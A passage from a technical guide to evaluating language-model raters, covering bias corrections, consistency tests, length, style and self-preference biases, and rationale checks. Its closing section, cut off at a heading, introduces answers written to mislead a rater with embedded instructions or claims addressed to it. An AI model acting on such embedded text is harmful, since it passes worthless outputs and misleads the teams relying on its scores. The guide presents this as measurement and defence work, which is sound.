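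The method also assumes that each rater has the same error rates for every model, which was false in Fiedler's biology data. Its advantage over voting is that it can estimate how much feedback is invalid without identifying which feedback that is. All 14 raters missed the same quarter or so of the invalid feedback, so no vote could catch it, but a regression can still account for it.

### Reporting the result

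Researchers often report a high kappa for a model rater and then run significance tests directly on its scores. Suppose people would pass 80% of the outputs from each of two systems, but the rater passes 80% of one system's outputs and 83% of the other's because it is biased toward the second system's style. With 10,000 outputs from each system, the difference is more than five times its standard error, so it will be highly significant in a test.

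Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was almost perfect. This may well be because when a rater has little noise, even a small bias becomes statistically significant. Arawjo also shows that a real rater with "substantial agreement" produced a significant result that was entirely false, and provides versions of nine common tests that include the PPI correction.

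A corrected score needs more explanation than a raw one. Fiedler asks researchers to name the correction, give the number of human labels, and say whether people labeled outputs from every system or only one. Researchers should also report the rater's sensitivity and specificity for each system, and state which sources of error the confidence interval covers.

The bootstrap needs care here because the labelled sample is often small, even when the model has rated thousands of outputs. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals are often miscalibrated below about 100 items, so a nominal 95% interval may not contain the true value 95% of the time. Small samples also cause a problem for PPI++, which must estimate its weight from the same few labels. Arawjo's software therefore pulls the estimated weight toward a more stable value and accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate.

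## Consistency across repeats, order, wording and versions

The corrections in the previous section work only if the rater judges the labelled sample and the large set in the same way. They can fail if a verdict depends on something unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first in the prompt or which model version the provider runs that week. A consistency test changes one such thing, keeps the outputs the same and counts how many verdicts change. Most of these tests need no human labels, so they are cheap but can't show whether the verdicts are right.

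| Source of inconsistency | What the tester changes | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing | Test-retest reliability |
| Order | The positions of two answers | Share of changed verdicts, position bias |
| Wording | The phrasing of the prompt or the rated answer | Share of changed verdicts |
| Grading scale | The range or the labels | Agreement between rescaled scores |
| Circular preferences | Which two of three answers the rater compares | Share of triples that form a circle |
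| Model updates | Only the date | Changed verdicts and new error rates on labelled items |

### Repeated runs

Researchers often measure test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a rater scores 100 mottos twice, passes 80% of them each time and changes its verdict on eight mottos. Two verdicts picked at random would differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.75, which is below 0.8, a common threshold for good reliability, even though the rater repeated 92% of its verdicts.

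How often a rater repeats its verdict depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Suppose a rater gives FAIL a probability of 55% and PASS a probability of 45%. At temperature 1 it picks according to these probabilities, so two runs disagree about half the time. At temperature 0 it always picks the more probable word, so every run answers FAIL even though the two verdicts were almost equally probable.

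Repeats at temperature 0 test little more than whether the software returns the same output for the same input. The output can still vary, because tiny numerical differences between runs on shared servers can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *Reliability without Validity* ran every rater at temperature 0 and made sure the service generated each reply afresh instead of returning a stored one. Test-retest reliability on MT-Bench still ranged from 0.888 to 0.992.

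*Rating Roulette* measured repeats with the randomness left on, at a temperature of 0.6. Three open-weight models rated the same items three times. One task was SummaC, a benchmark that asks whether a summary is consistent with its source article, and another was MT-Bench. The last three columns show balanced accuracy on SummaC:

| Rater | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | One run | Majority of three | Randomness off |
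|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or telling the model to reason step by step, made almost no difference to alpha. Using up to ten runs didn't change alpha either, as expected, because extra runs only make the estimate of the rater's consistency more precise.

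*Rating Roulette* concludes that turning off randomness makes raters less accurate. The evidence is weak because the loss is only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between single runs. The paper also has no human baseline for self-agreement, since the benchmarks don't have people rate the same item twice. The nearest comparison is agreement between different people, which had an alpha of 0.48 on MT-Bench, only a little lower than Qwen's agreement with itself.

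A rater can also give almost the same scores every time and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two locally run models score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average scores from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, so the more consistent rater agreed less with people. Both raters are small and old, and GPT-2, a tiny 2019-era model, wrote the answers, so the gap between consistency and agreement with people may be narrower for current systems.

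### Swapped order

To test for order effects, a tester has the rater compare each pair twice, with the answers in opposite positions. Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of mottos this way and picks a different motto the second time on 20 of them. On the other 80 pairs the winner stands first once and second once, which gives 80 first-place wins in 160 verdicts. If the rater always chose the first motto on the 20 changed pairs, they add 40 more:

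position bias = |share of verdicts for the first answer − 0.5| = |120 / 200 − 0.5| = 0.10

If the rater chose the motto shown first both times on ten of those pairs and the motto shown second both times on the other ten, the 20 pairs would add only 20 first-place wins. The share would then be 100 / 200 and the position bias would be zero, but 20 of the rater's 100 verdicts would still depend on the order and be unreliable. Testers therefore need to measure both the position bias and how often the verdict changes with the order.

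These are some of the results in *Reliability without Validity*:

| Rater | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
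| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Median of all raters tested | | | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test-retest reliability and the highest position bias. A rater that always picks the first answer would repeat itself perfectly, so the two results don't conflict.

MiniMax changed nearly as many verdicts as Qwen when the order was different, but its position bias was close to zero, as in the evenly split example. Some of its changes were noise, since a test-retest reliability of 0.888 implies that roughly 6 or 7% of its verdicts changed between runs even in the same order. Most of the 18% would still come from order effects that favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on others.

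The study reports a position bias of 0.192 for Qwen, which is higher than its share of changed verdicts would allow without ties. In that case, position bias can't exceed half the share of changed verdicts, as in the worked example, where 20% gave at most 0.10. Qwen's share was 0.189, so its position bias should be at most 0.095. The researchers may have treated ties differently in the two measures, or used a scale twice as large for position bias. The discrepancy affects the study's proposed limit of 0.10 for position bias, but not its main finding that swapping the order changed about 19% of Qwen's verdicts, while repeating the prompt changed hardly any.

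Order mattered more on JudgeBench, probably because a rater that can't tell which answer is correct is more easily swayed by position. Llama's share of changed verdicts more than tripled. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two raters with the highest kappa there, changed only about 2% of their verdicts. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* found rates of 25 to 50%. The best raters have therefore improved a great deal, but some cheaper ones are still in that range on hard questions.

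### Wording and layout

A tester can rephrase either the rater's instructions or the answers it rates. To test the instructions, the tester writes several prompts with the same meaning and uses each on the same outputs. Comparing only the pass rates can hide changes in individual verdicts. Suppose one prompt passes 405 of 500 mottos and another passes 415, a difference of two percentage points. If 30 mottos pass only with the first prompt and 40 pass only with the second, the phrasing changes the verdict on 70 mottos, or 14%.

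A reworded prompt must keep the criterion the same. Changing "appeals to the audience" to "strongly appeals to the audience" sets a higher standard, so the verdicts should change. Adding detail can also settle cases that the shorter version left open. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) tested five older models with no definition of a criterion, a short phrase or a full paragraph. Longer definitions generally made repeated scores somewhat more alike.

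To test the effect of rewriting the answers, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, released the Judge Reliability Harness in February 2026. This open-source software has one language model rewrite each answer and another check that the new version deserves the intended score. A person can then accept, edit or reject it. The harness makes these changes:

- It alters only the layout, with blank lines, extra spaces or indentation.
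- It paraphrases the answer.
- It makes the answer longer or shorter while keeping its content.
- It rewrites the answer so that it breaks the rubric and the verdict should change.
- It writes new answers for each level of a grading scale.
- It edits the log of an agent's work to add or remove a violation.

It also resubmits unchanged answers. The rewrites that break the rubric are an important check because a rater that passed every answer would be perfectly consistent across layout changes, paraphrases and repeats.

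Dev and colleagues used the harness to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. None was reliable on every benchmark, and Llama, the cheapest, did best overall. The table shows how often, on average, the four raters gave the expected score. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain responses to harmful requests, and PERSUADE contains school essays with scores from 1 to 6.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | New layout | Paraphrased | Rewritten to break the rubric |
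|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 83% | 78% | 58% | 50% |
| HarmBench | 68% | 56% | 72% | 63% |
| PERSUADE | 38% | 43% | 60% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally reduce reliability more than paraphrases do. These percentages don't support that conclusion well, because they combine consistency with accuracy. A rater that gave each essay the same wrong score in every test would score 0%, despite being perfectly consistent. It is fairer to compare each result with the result for the unchanged answers. Layout changes did not lower the result on PERSUADE, where the raters also did poorly on the original essays. They lowered it by 12 points on HarmBench, while paraphrasing lowered it by 25 points on FORTRESS.

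Each test used only about 10 to 16 items, so a single verdict could move a rater's result by 6 to 10 percentage points. The experiment gives stronger evidence that the tool works than it does for ranking one kind of change as worse than another. A team with its own raters can get a clearer result by comparing each rater's verdict on each item before and after the change.

In the tests on agents' logs, Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in these tests, missed 5 of 16 inserted violations, while the other three raters missed 2 each. Gemini wrongly flagged 4 of 16 logs that the harness had corrected, compared with 1 for each of the others. People had to edit 14 of the 16 logs with inserted violations, partly because the model rewriting them resisted producing harmful content.

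Human checks also matter for simpler rewrites. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen 2.5 72B to grade students' science answers. Paraphrasing had little effect, but automatically replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy more than any other change, including typing errors. In the two failures the researchers examined, however, the new words had altered the meaning or broken the grammar, so the lower grade may have been correct and the test at fault.

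### Grading scale

The 12 students and six models in the study by Li and colleagues scored the same 150 items on three scales. Raters could use fractions on all of them, so 3.7 out of 5 could express the same judgment as 74 out of 100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the scale from 0 to 5:

| Scale | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
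|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0 to 5 scale's lead over the 0 to 100 scale is too small to matter much, since with 150 items each ICC has a margin of error of roughly 0.04. Its lead over the 0 to 10 scale is larger and persisted when the researchers reran two of the models at four temperatures. But the human scores may explain part of that lead, since agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0 to 5 scale to 0.836 on the 0 to 10 scale, while agreement among the six female students hardly changed.

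The best scale also depended on the task. It was 0 to 100 for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 for MT-Bench. A team could reasonably start with 0 to 5 but would need to test that choice on its own validation set.

The study also compared each model's own scores across the three scales, after converting them to a common range. The ICC averaged 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for MT-Bench, and one small model, Mistral 7B, reached only 0.48 on MT-Bench. Multiplying a score out of 5 by 20 therefore doesn't reliably give the score the same rater would have chosen out of 100, particularly on open-ended tasks.

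Changing the number of labels can alter the task. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, kappa with human graders fell from 0.51 with two labels to 0.34 with five, and accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. The five labels included categories such as "partially correct" and "irrelevant", so the rater had to decide what was wrong with an answer as well as whether it was wrong. The rater often accepted partially correct answers as correct. This error matters less if a team only needs to catch clear failures.

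### Circular preferences

A rater that compares answers in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits all three preferences, so which answer looks best depends on which comparisons the team ran. This can happen when the rater gives weight to different qualities in different pairs, such as choosing A over B for energy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for relevance. Pointwise scores, which rate each answer separately, can't form such a cycle because numbers have a fixed order.

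To test for circles, a tester takes sets of three answers and has the rater compare all three pairs in each set. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, of which two are circles, so a rater that chose at random would produce a circle in 25% of sets. Noise alone can also produce quite a few. If A really is better than B, B is better than C, and the rater gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time, the expected share of circles is:

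0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%

Position bias can also produce circular preferences, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happens if the three answers are equally good, the rater favours whichever it sees first, and A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A. The tester therefore needs to have the rater compare each pair in both orders, more than once. A circle that persists is better evidence that the rater's criteria conflict.

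Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues in which leading model raters failed to keep consistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. That figure covers repeated comparisons as well as circular preferences, so it isn't comparable to the 25% expected from random choices.

### What averaging removes

If the noise in each run is independent, averaging k runs leaves a typical error of:

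typical error = √(bias² + noise² / k)

Suppose a rater scores answers from 0 to 100 with a bias of 5 points and noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. One run has a typical error of 11.2 points. Averaging four runs reduces it to 7.1 and averaging 16 reduces it to 5.6, but averaging more runs can't reduce it below the 5-point bias.

Averaging repeated scores helps more when the rater is noisy. When Lee, Hong and Thorne averaged five harmlessness scores from the 7B version of Llama 2, the correlation with GPT-4's scores rose from 0.42 to 0.52. For a version of Mistral 7B that was already consistent, it rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. In Tiwari's study, scores varied by less than half a point between runs, so averaging made little difference. Averaged over three runs, Llama's scores were still 23.0 points too high and Qwen's were 9.5 points too high.

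Majority voting on pass-or-fail verdicts works in a similar way. If a rater is right about an output 70% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Voting therefore improves accuracy on outputs the rater usually gets right and reduces it on outputs the rater usually gets wrong. In *Rating Roulette*, voting raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, so outputs of the first kind evidently outnumbered those of the second.

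Deng and colleagues used agreement across ten runs to decide which answers to leave to a person. With two labels and a low agreement threshold, the model graded 98.2% of answers and was right on 77.4% of them. When all ten runs had to agree, it graded 85.6% and was right on 81.1% of them. It had been right on only about half of the answers it no longer graded, so disagreement between runs identified doubtful verdicts. But even the unanimous verdicts were wrong 19% of the time, and more repeats of the same prompt would be unlikely to reveal those mistakes.

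Averaging a rater's scores over several runs can remove a bias if the runs vary whatever causes it. Averaging one run in each order of the answers largely cancels position bias, and averaging over several phrasings of the prompt reduces the effect of any one phrasing. Neither corrects a rater that is too lenient in every order and with every prompt.

### Model updates

A company that offers a model over the internet can change it without changing its name. *Reliability without Validity* warns that such updates sometimes happen without notice and describes its results as a snapshot of March and April 2026. Some of the models it tested had a date in their technical name, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, while others had a general name, such as gpt-4o. Choosing a dated version lowers the risk, but the software that runs the model can still change.

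A fixed set of labelled outputs can detect the effects:

1. Choose a few hundred outputs with human labels, including enough bad ones to measure specificity.
2. Rate them several times with the current rater to see how many verdicts normally change.
3. Rate them again on a regular schedule, and whenever the model, the prompt or a setting changes.
4. Compare the verdicts item by item, then recalculate sensitivity and specificity.

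Suppose the set has 200 good and 200 bad outputs, and an update makes the rater more lenient:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs passed | 180 (90%) | 192 (96%) |
| Bad outputs failed | 160 (80%) | 132 (66%) |
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% |

The rater's accuracy falls by only four points, but it now passes 34% of bad outputs instead of 20%. If 80% of a product's outputs are good, its measured pass rate rises from 76% to nearly 84% although the product hasn't changed. A team that released a new version in the same week could easily mistake the rise for an improvement.

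McNemar's test checks whether such a shift could be chance, using only the items whose verdict changed. Suppose 44 outputs went from FAIL to PASS and 4 went from PASS to FAIL:

(44 − 4)² / (44 + 4) = 33.3

Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, so this shift is very unlikely to be noise. Smaller shifts are harder to detect with a noisy rater. If an update only moved eight verdicts from FAIL to PASS, the result would be 8² / 8 = 8, which is significant. If noise also changed ten verdicts in each direction, the result would be (18 − 10)² / 28 = 2.3, which is not. Temperature 0 suppresses these random changes, which makes a real shift easier to detect but also makes temperature 0 a poor setting for testing reliability.

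The team needs the human labels to tell whether an update made the rater better or worse, because unlabelled outputs would show only that the scores had changed. Even if the rater improves, its new scores aren't comparable with older ones, so the team needs to use the new version to rate the earlier systems' saved outputs again. The labelled set also becomes less representative as the product changes. The team can add recent outputs to test the rater on current material, and keep the original ones as a separate group for long-term comparison.

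## Biases toward length, style and familiar text

A tester can detect a model's preference for long or neatly formatted answers by editing answers and having the model rate them again, or by using regression to analyse its ratings of ordinary answers. Repeated runs can't reveal this preference.

### Editing one feature

The tester changes a single feature of an answer, such as its length, and has the rater compare the two versions. If the edit leaves the quality unchanged, an unbiased rater should call a tie or pick each version equally often. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, converts the verdicts into a score from −1 to 1:

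bias score = share of pairs where the version with the feature wins − share where the other version wins

If the rater prefers the longer version in 30 of 50 pairs, prefers the shorter in 10 and calls 10 ties, the bias score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. For a pointwise rater, the tester can use the average difference between the two versions' scores.

It is hard to change an answer's length without also changing its quality, because padding can bury the useful part or add a detail that helps. Soumik therefore added a control that paired 25 thorough answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length. A good rater should prefer the full answers to the cut copies, but should not prefer padded answers to the originals. Testers should also show each pair in both orders, to cancel position bias, and ask people whether the edit left the quality unchanged.

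### Regression on existing ratings

If people and a model have rated the same ordinary answers, no editing is necessary. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that uses regression to separate the effects of the rater, the system that wrote the answer, and features such as length. For scores from 1 to 10, the simplest version is:

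φ = β₀ + β₁ × rater

Here "rater" is +1 for the model and −1 for the person, and φ is a position on a continuous scale. The regression also estimates the cutpoints that divide this scale into the ten scores.

Suppose β₁ is −0.5. The model and the person are two units apart in the coding, so the difference between them is 2 × (−0.5) = −1 in log-odds. Since e⁻¹ is about 0.37, the model's odds of giving an answer 7 or more are 0.37 times the person's. If the person gives 7 or more to half of the answers, the model does so for about 27%. The regression assumes that the same factor applies at every other threshold, which would be wrong for a rater that is strict only with the best answers.

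This coefficient measures strictness. To look for length bias, Dubois and colleagues add length as a predictor, but its coefficient alone can't separate bias from quality, because longer answers may deserve higher scores. Another term, which multiplies rater by length, compares the model's response to length with the person's:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × rater + β₂ × length + β₃ × rater × length

Suppose length is in hundreds of words, β₂ is 0.3 and β₃ is 0.2. Each extra 100 words then adds 0.5 to φ when the model rates and 0.1 when the person rates. The odds of a higher score rise by 65% for the model and 11% for the person. The 11% may reflect a real advantage of longer answers, but the person doesn't share the rest of the model's preference for length.

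The framework gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that differences between −0.18 and 0.18 on this scale, equivalent to a change in the odds of up to about 20%, are too small to matter.

The regression can also show why raters disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially once the researchers removed each rater's average strictness. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in strictness rather than noise. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real raters are.

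A regression can also attribute an effect to the wrong feature. If longer answers tend to have more headings and the regression includes only length, its estimate for length will also reflect the effect of headings. A careful edit avoids this problem, but the edited answers may not resemble what systems write.

### Conflicting results on length

In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between a rater's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 raters. The researchers conclude that teams no longer need to put length bias in the foreground when they use standard pairwise rubrics, although they caution that they tested only one rubric. Soumik, however, found strong preferences for longer answers in some raters. The two studies have five raters in common:

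| Rater | Length correlation, *Reliability without Validity* | Bias score for longer answers, Soumik | Bias score for markdown, Soumik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two length columns measure different things. The correlations come from MT-Bench, where different chatbots wrote the two answers, so quality varies along with length. Soumik's scores come from 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and a padded version of it (178 words on average). If there are no ties, a score of +0.44 means the longer version won 72% of the pairs.

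A correlation that doesn't hold quality fixed can hide a bias or suggest one that isn't there. Consider 100 pairs in which the longer answer is better in 40 and the shorter one in 60:

| Rater | Picks the longer answer when it is better | Picks the longer answer when it is worse | Picks the longer answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 40% |
| Biased toward length | 40 of 40 | 10 of 60 | 50% |

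The biased rater picks the longer answer half the time, so it seems neutral even though all its mistakes favour length. The perfect rater seems to prefer short answers. To see the bias, the tester has to separate the pairs where the longer answer is better from those where the shorter one is.

The correlations in *Reliability without Validity* are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, yet most of the 21 values are below 0.005. Each rater saw every pair in both orders, and the analysis may have reversed the verdicts for the second order but not the lengths, which would make the two orders cancel out. This is only a guess, but the values are too small to be strong evidence that length bias has disappeared.

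With 50 pairs, Soumik's bias scores have a margin of error of up to 0.28, so the scores for Claude and GPT-4o are compatible with no bias, and Flash's is borderline. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, and people or other models may pad answers differently.

The original scoring was also wrong. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter, but Soumik scored the pairs by position instead of length and concluded that all five raters preferred concise answers. Scoring by actual length reversed the result for three raters. The published paper still lists the old conclusion among its main claims.

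The evidence for length bias is fairly good for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the control, all five raters preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

A rater's prompt can also affect its length bias. Soumik tested a prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, and showed the answers in both orders. Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its length score went from −0.12 to +0.14, and GPT-4o's went from −0.04 to +0.28. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which could reward length. But the rubric can't be the only cause, because reasoning without it raised GPT-4o's length score almost as much. A team that improves its rater's prompt therefore needs to repeat the bias tests, even if agreement with people has risen.

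### Style

The last column of the table shows that markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists, had a larger effect. Soumik had the five raters compare 50 answers in markdown with the same content in plain prose, in both orders. Four of the raters strongly preferred markdown.

A preference for markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. *Auditing the Judge* argues more generally that each supposed bias should be checked against what people prefer. Soumik and one volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

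Two people are a small sample, and they made the same choice on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. Even so, sampling error in the human figure can't easily explain the size of the gap for the two Gemini models. A model rater can have roughly the same formatting preferences as these two readers, as GPT-4o does.

The preference also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for maths answers, but in creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to read, so part of the raters' preference may be justified. The human check doesn't settle this because its results aren't separated by topic.

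The right amount of formatting also depends on the product. The two people saw headings and bold text, while a model receives the symbols that produce them. If an application shows plain text, its users see those symbols too, and a rater biased toward markdown will reward answers that look broken on screen. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before comparing systems, which makes sense unless the team also wants to measure formatting.

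### Self-preference

Self-preference is a rater's tendency to favour answers from its own model or model family. Giving its own answers high scores doesn't prove that a rater has this bias, because those answers may be better. In this invented example, people and two model raters score the outputs of systems A and B from 1 to 10. Rater A is the same model as system A, and rater B is the same model as system B.

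| Rater | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Rater A | 7.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 |
| Rater B | 6.4 | 6.6 | −0.2 |

Rater A scores its own system 1.5 points above rater B's, but people score it only 0.5 points above, so rater A's estimated self-preference is 1.0 point. Rater B scores its own system 0.2 points above rater A's, but people score it 0.5 points below, so rater B's estimated self-preference is 0.7 points. Without the human scores, a tester would know only that the two raters differ by 1.7 points, the sum of their biases, and couldn't tell how much of that difference came from each rater.

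Dubois and colleagues make the same comparison with regression. They include one coefficient for the general difference between the systems, and another for each combination of rater and system, which shows how that rater departs from the general view of the system. In their simulated example, the estimates suggested self-preference, but the plausible ranges overlapped, so they would need more data to be sure.

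Human scores are a poor control if people miss factual errors. For questions with an answer key, a tester can instead compare how often rater A accepts wrong answers from its own model and from other models. Rater A may accept more of its own model's wrong answers because the wording is familiar or because it makes the same factual mistakes. To separate these causes, the tester can have a third model reword every answer without changing its content. The preference came from the wording if it disappears after this step, and probably from shared mistakes if it remains.

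Evidence from recent models is limited. Soumik used 50 pairs of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and another 100 pairs to cover the other families. The raters' preferences varied and did not consistently favour their own family. The paper doesn't report the scores from the additional pairs, and with only 25 pairs per match-up, each score would have a margin of error of up to 0.39. The models wrote their answers independently, so a preference could reflect a difference in quality.

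*UDA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reports significant biases that differ between model raters, so the ranking of systems depends on which model does the rating. Soumik also cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that found no strong relation between a rater's capability and its self-preference. If that holds generally, choosing a stronger rater won't solve self-preference. This evidence doesn't give a single figure for bias in current raters, so a team needs to test its own combination of raters and systems.

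### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model later rates the small model against a rival, it may prefer the small model's answers because they resemble its own. Researchers call this preference leakage. It is harder to notice than self-preference because the two models have different names and may come from different companies.

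In a controlled test, the tester trains one copy of a model on answers from model A and another copy on answers from model B, then has A, B and a group of people rate both copies. The calculation is the same as in the self-preference table. The human scores are still necessary because one set of training answers may be better than the other.

For commercial models, outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to run this test or rule out leakage. Comparing rankings from several developers' raters gives some protection. If a system does much better with one rater than with the others, leakage is a possible reason. But leakage is still possible when all the raters give similar results, because they may have learned from the same source.

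### Right verdicts for reasons people would reject

A rater can reach the same verdict as people while relying on the features described above. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wanted short ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Experts preferred answer B, which left out the idea of playing in advance, to answer A, which left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit.

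OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3 gave included the name, the limit and B's omission, which matched three of the experts' four points. The reasons o3-mini gave included B's "Under 100 Characters" heading, emojis and neatly labelled options, which matched none of the experts' points.

The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, call their measure of this Rationale Consistency. It takes four steps:

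1. Break an expert's explanation into separate reasons, each tied to specific evidence.
2. Have the rater list five reasons, in order of importance, before its verdict.
3. Have another model match the two lists one to one, giving each match a score from 0 to 1. The one-to-one rule stops a single vague reason from counting several times.
4. Divide the total by the number of human reasons, and average over all the comparisons.

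For the ads, o3 scores 3/4 = 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0.

The best of the nineteen models tested scored only around 0.4. Over the whole test set, o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its Rationale Consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower Rationale Consistency than Gemini 3 Pro, despite similar accuracy. The choice of matching model made little difference, since scores from Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated.

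The score is the share of the expert's reasons that the rater found, so a valid reason that the expert didn't mention doesn't raise it. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that people would reject 60% of the rater's reasons. The human lists contain three to seven reasons, and a rater limited to five can't score above 5/7 = 0.71 on a list of seven. A second expert's score would be a useful comparison, but the study doesn't report one.

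Familiar text may also affect the results. GPT-5 scored highest of several models on the main test set, for which it had also turned the experts' explanations into lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on a second set, where people wrote the lists themselves. The second set covers only creative writing, so the change in ranking could also reflect the models' different strengths.

The training experiment is stronger evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models as raters, rewarding one version for the right verdict and the other only if both its verdict and its reasons matched those of people.

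| Rater | Rationale Consistency, main set | Rationale Consistency, creative writing | Reasons that cite specific evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 | 93.6% |
| Trained on verdicts | 0.21 | 0.17 | 45.4% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 | 98.7% |

The two trained versions chose the right verdict almost equally often during training. But the version trained only on verdicts increasingly gave generic reasons, such as one answer being "more detailed", because its reward didn't depend on checking the evidence. Training on reasons helped much less in creative writing, where the score barely rose above its starting point.

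On new data from JudgeBench, training on reasons as well as verdicts raised accuracy from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger rater and from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller one. This is consistent with raters trained only on verdicts relying on cues that are less reliable in new data. For example, suppose a rater accepts any answer whose heading claims it is under the character limit. If 95% of these claims are true in the test set, the rater will be right about 95% of the answers that make them. If only 60% are true in new data, it will wrongly accept the other 40%. A rater that counts the characters would do equally well on both.

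The approach needs detailed human explanations, which are expensive, and a good list of reasons doesn't prove that those reasons determined the verdict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the rater began to give verdicts that contradicted them. When they added together separate rewards for the reasons and the verdict, 16.5% of verdicts were inconsistent with the reasons, compared with 0.9% when both had to be right to earn a reward. Editing the text being rated is a more direct way to check what determined the verdict. If removing the "Under 100 Characters" heading changes the verdict, the rater was relying on the heading, regardless of the reasons it listed.

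## Inputs written to mislead the rater

A model rater receives its instructions and the text it rates in the same prompt. The ThemeBuilder rater, for example, receives its criteria together with the motto. Words in the motto can therefore change how the model rates, whereas an answer can't change how a conventional marking program marks, because the program's code is kept separate from the answers. Headings or quotation marks can show the model where the motto starts and ends, but it sometimes still treats the words inside as instructions rather than as material to be rated.

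The writer of an answer can influence a model-based rater's verdict without improving the answer. Published tests have used empty or stock answers that make no attempt at the task, answers that stay the same whatever the question, and answers containing instructions or claims addressed to the rater. Researchers can measure the false-positive rate without human labels because these answers are worthless by design, so every acceptance is a mistake.

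### Empty and stock answers

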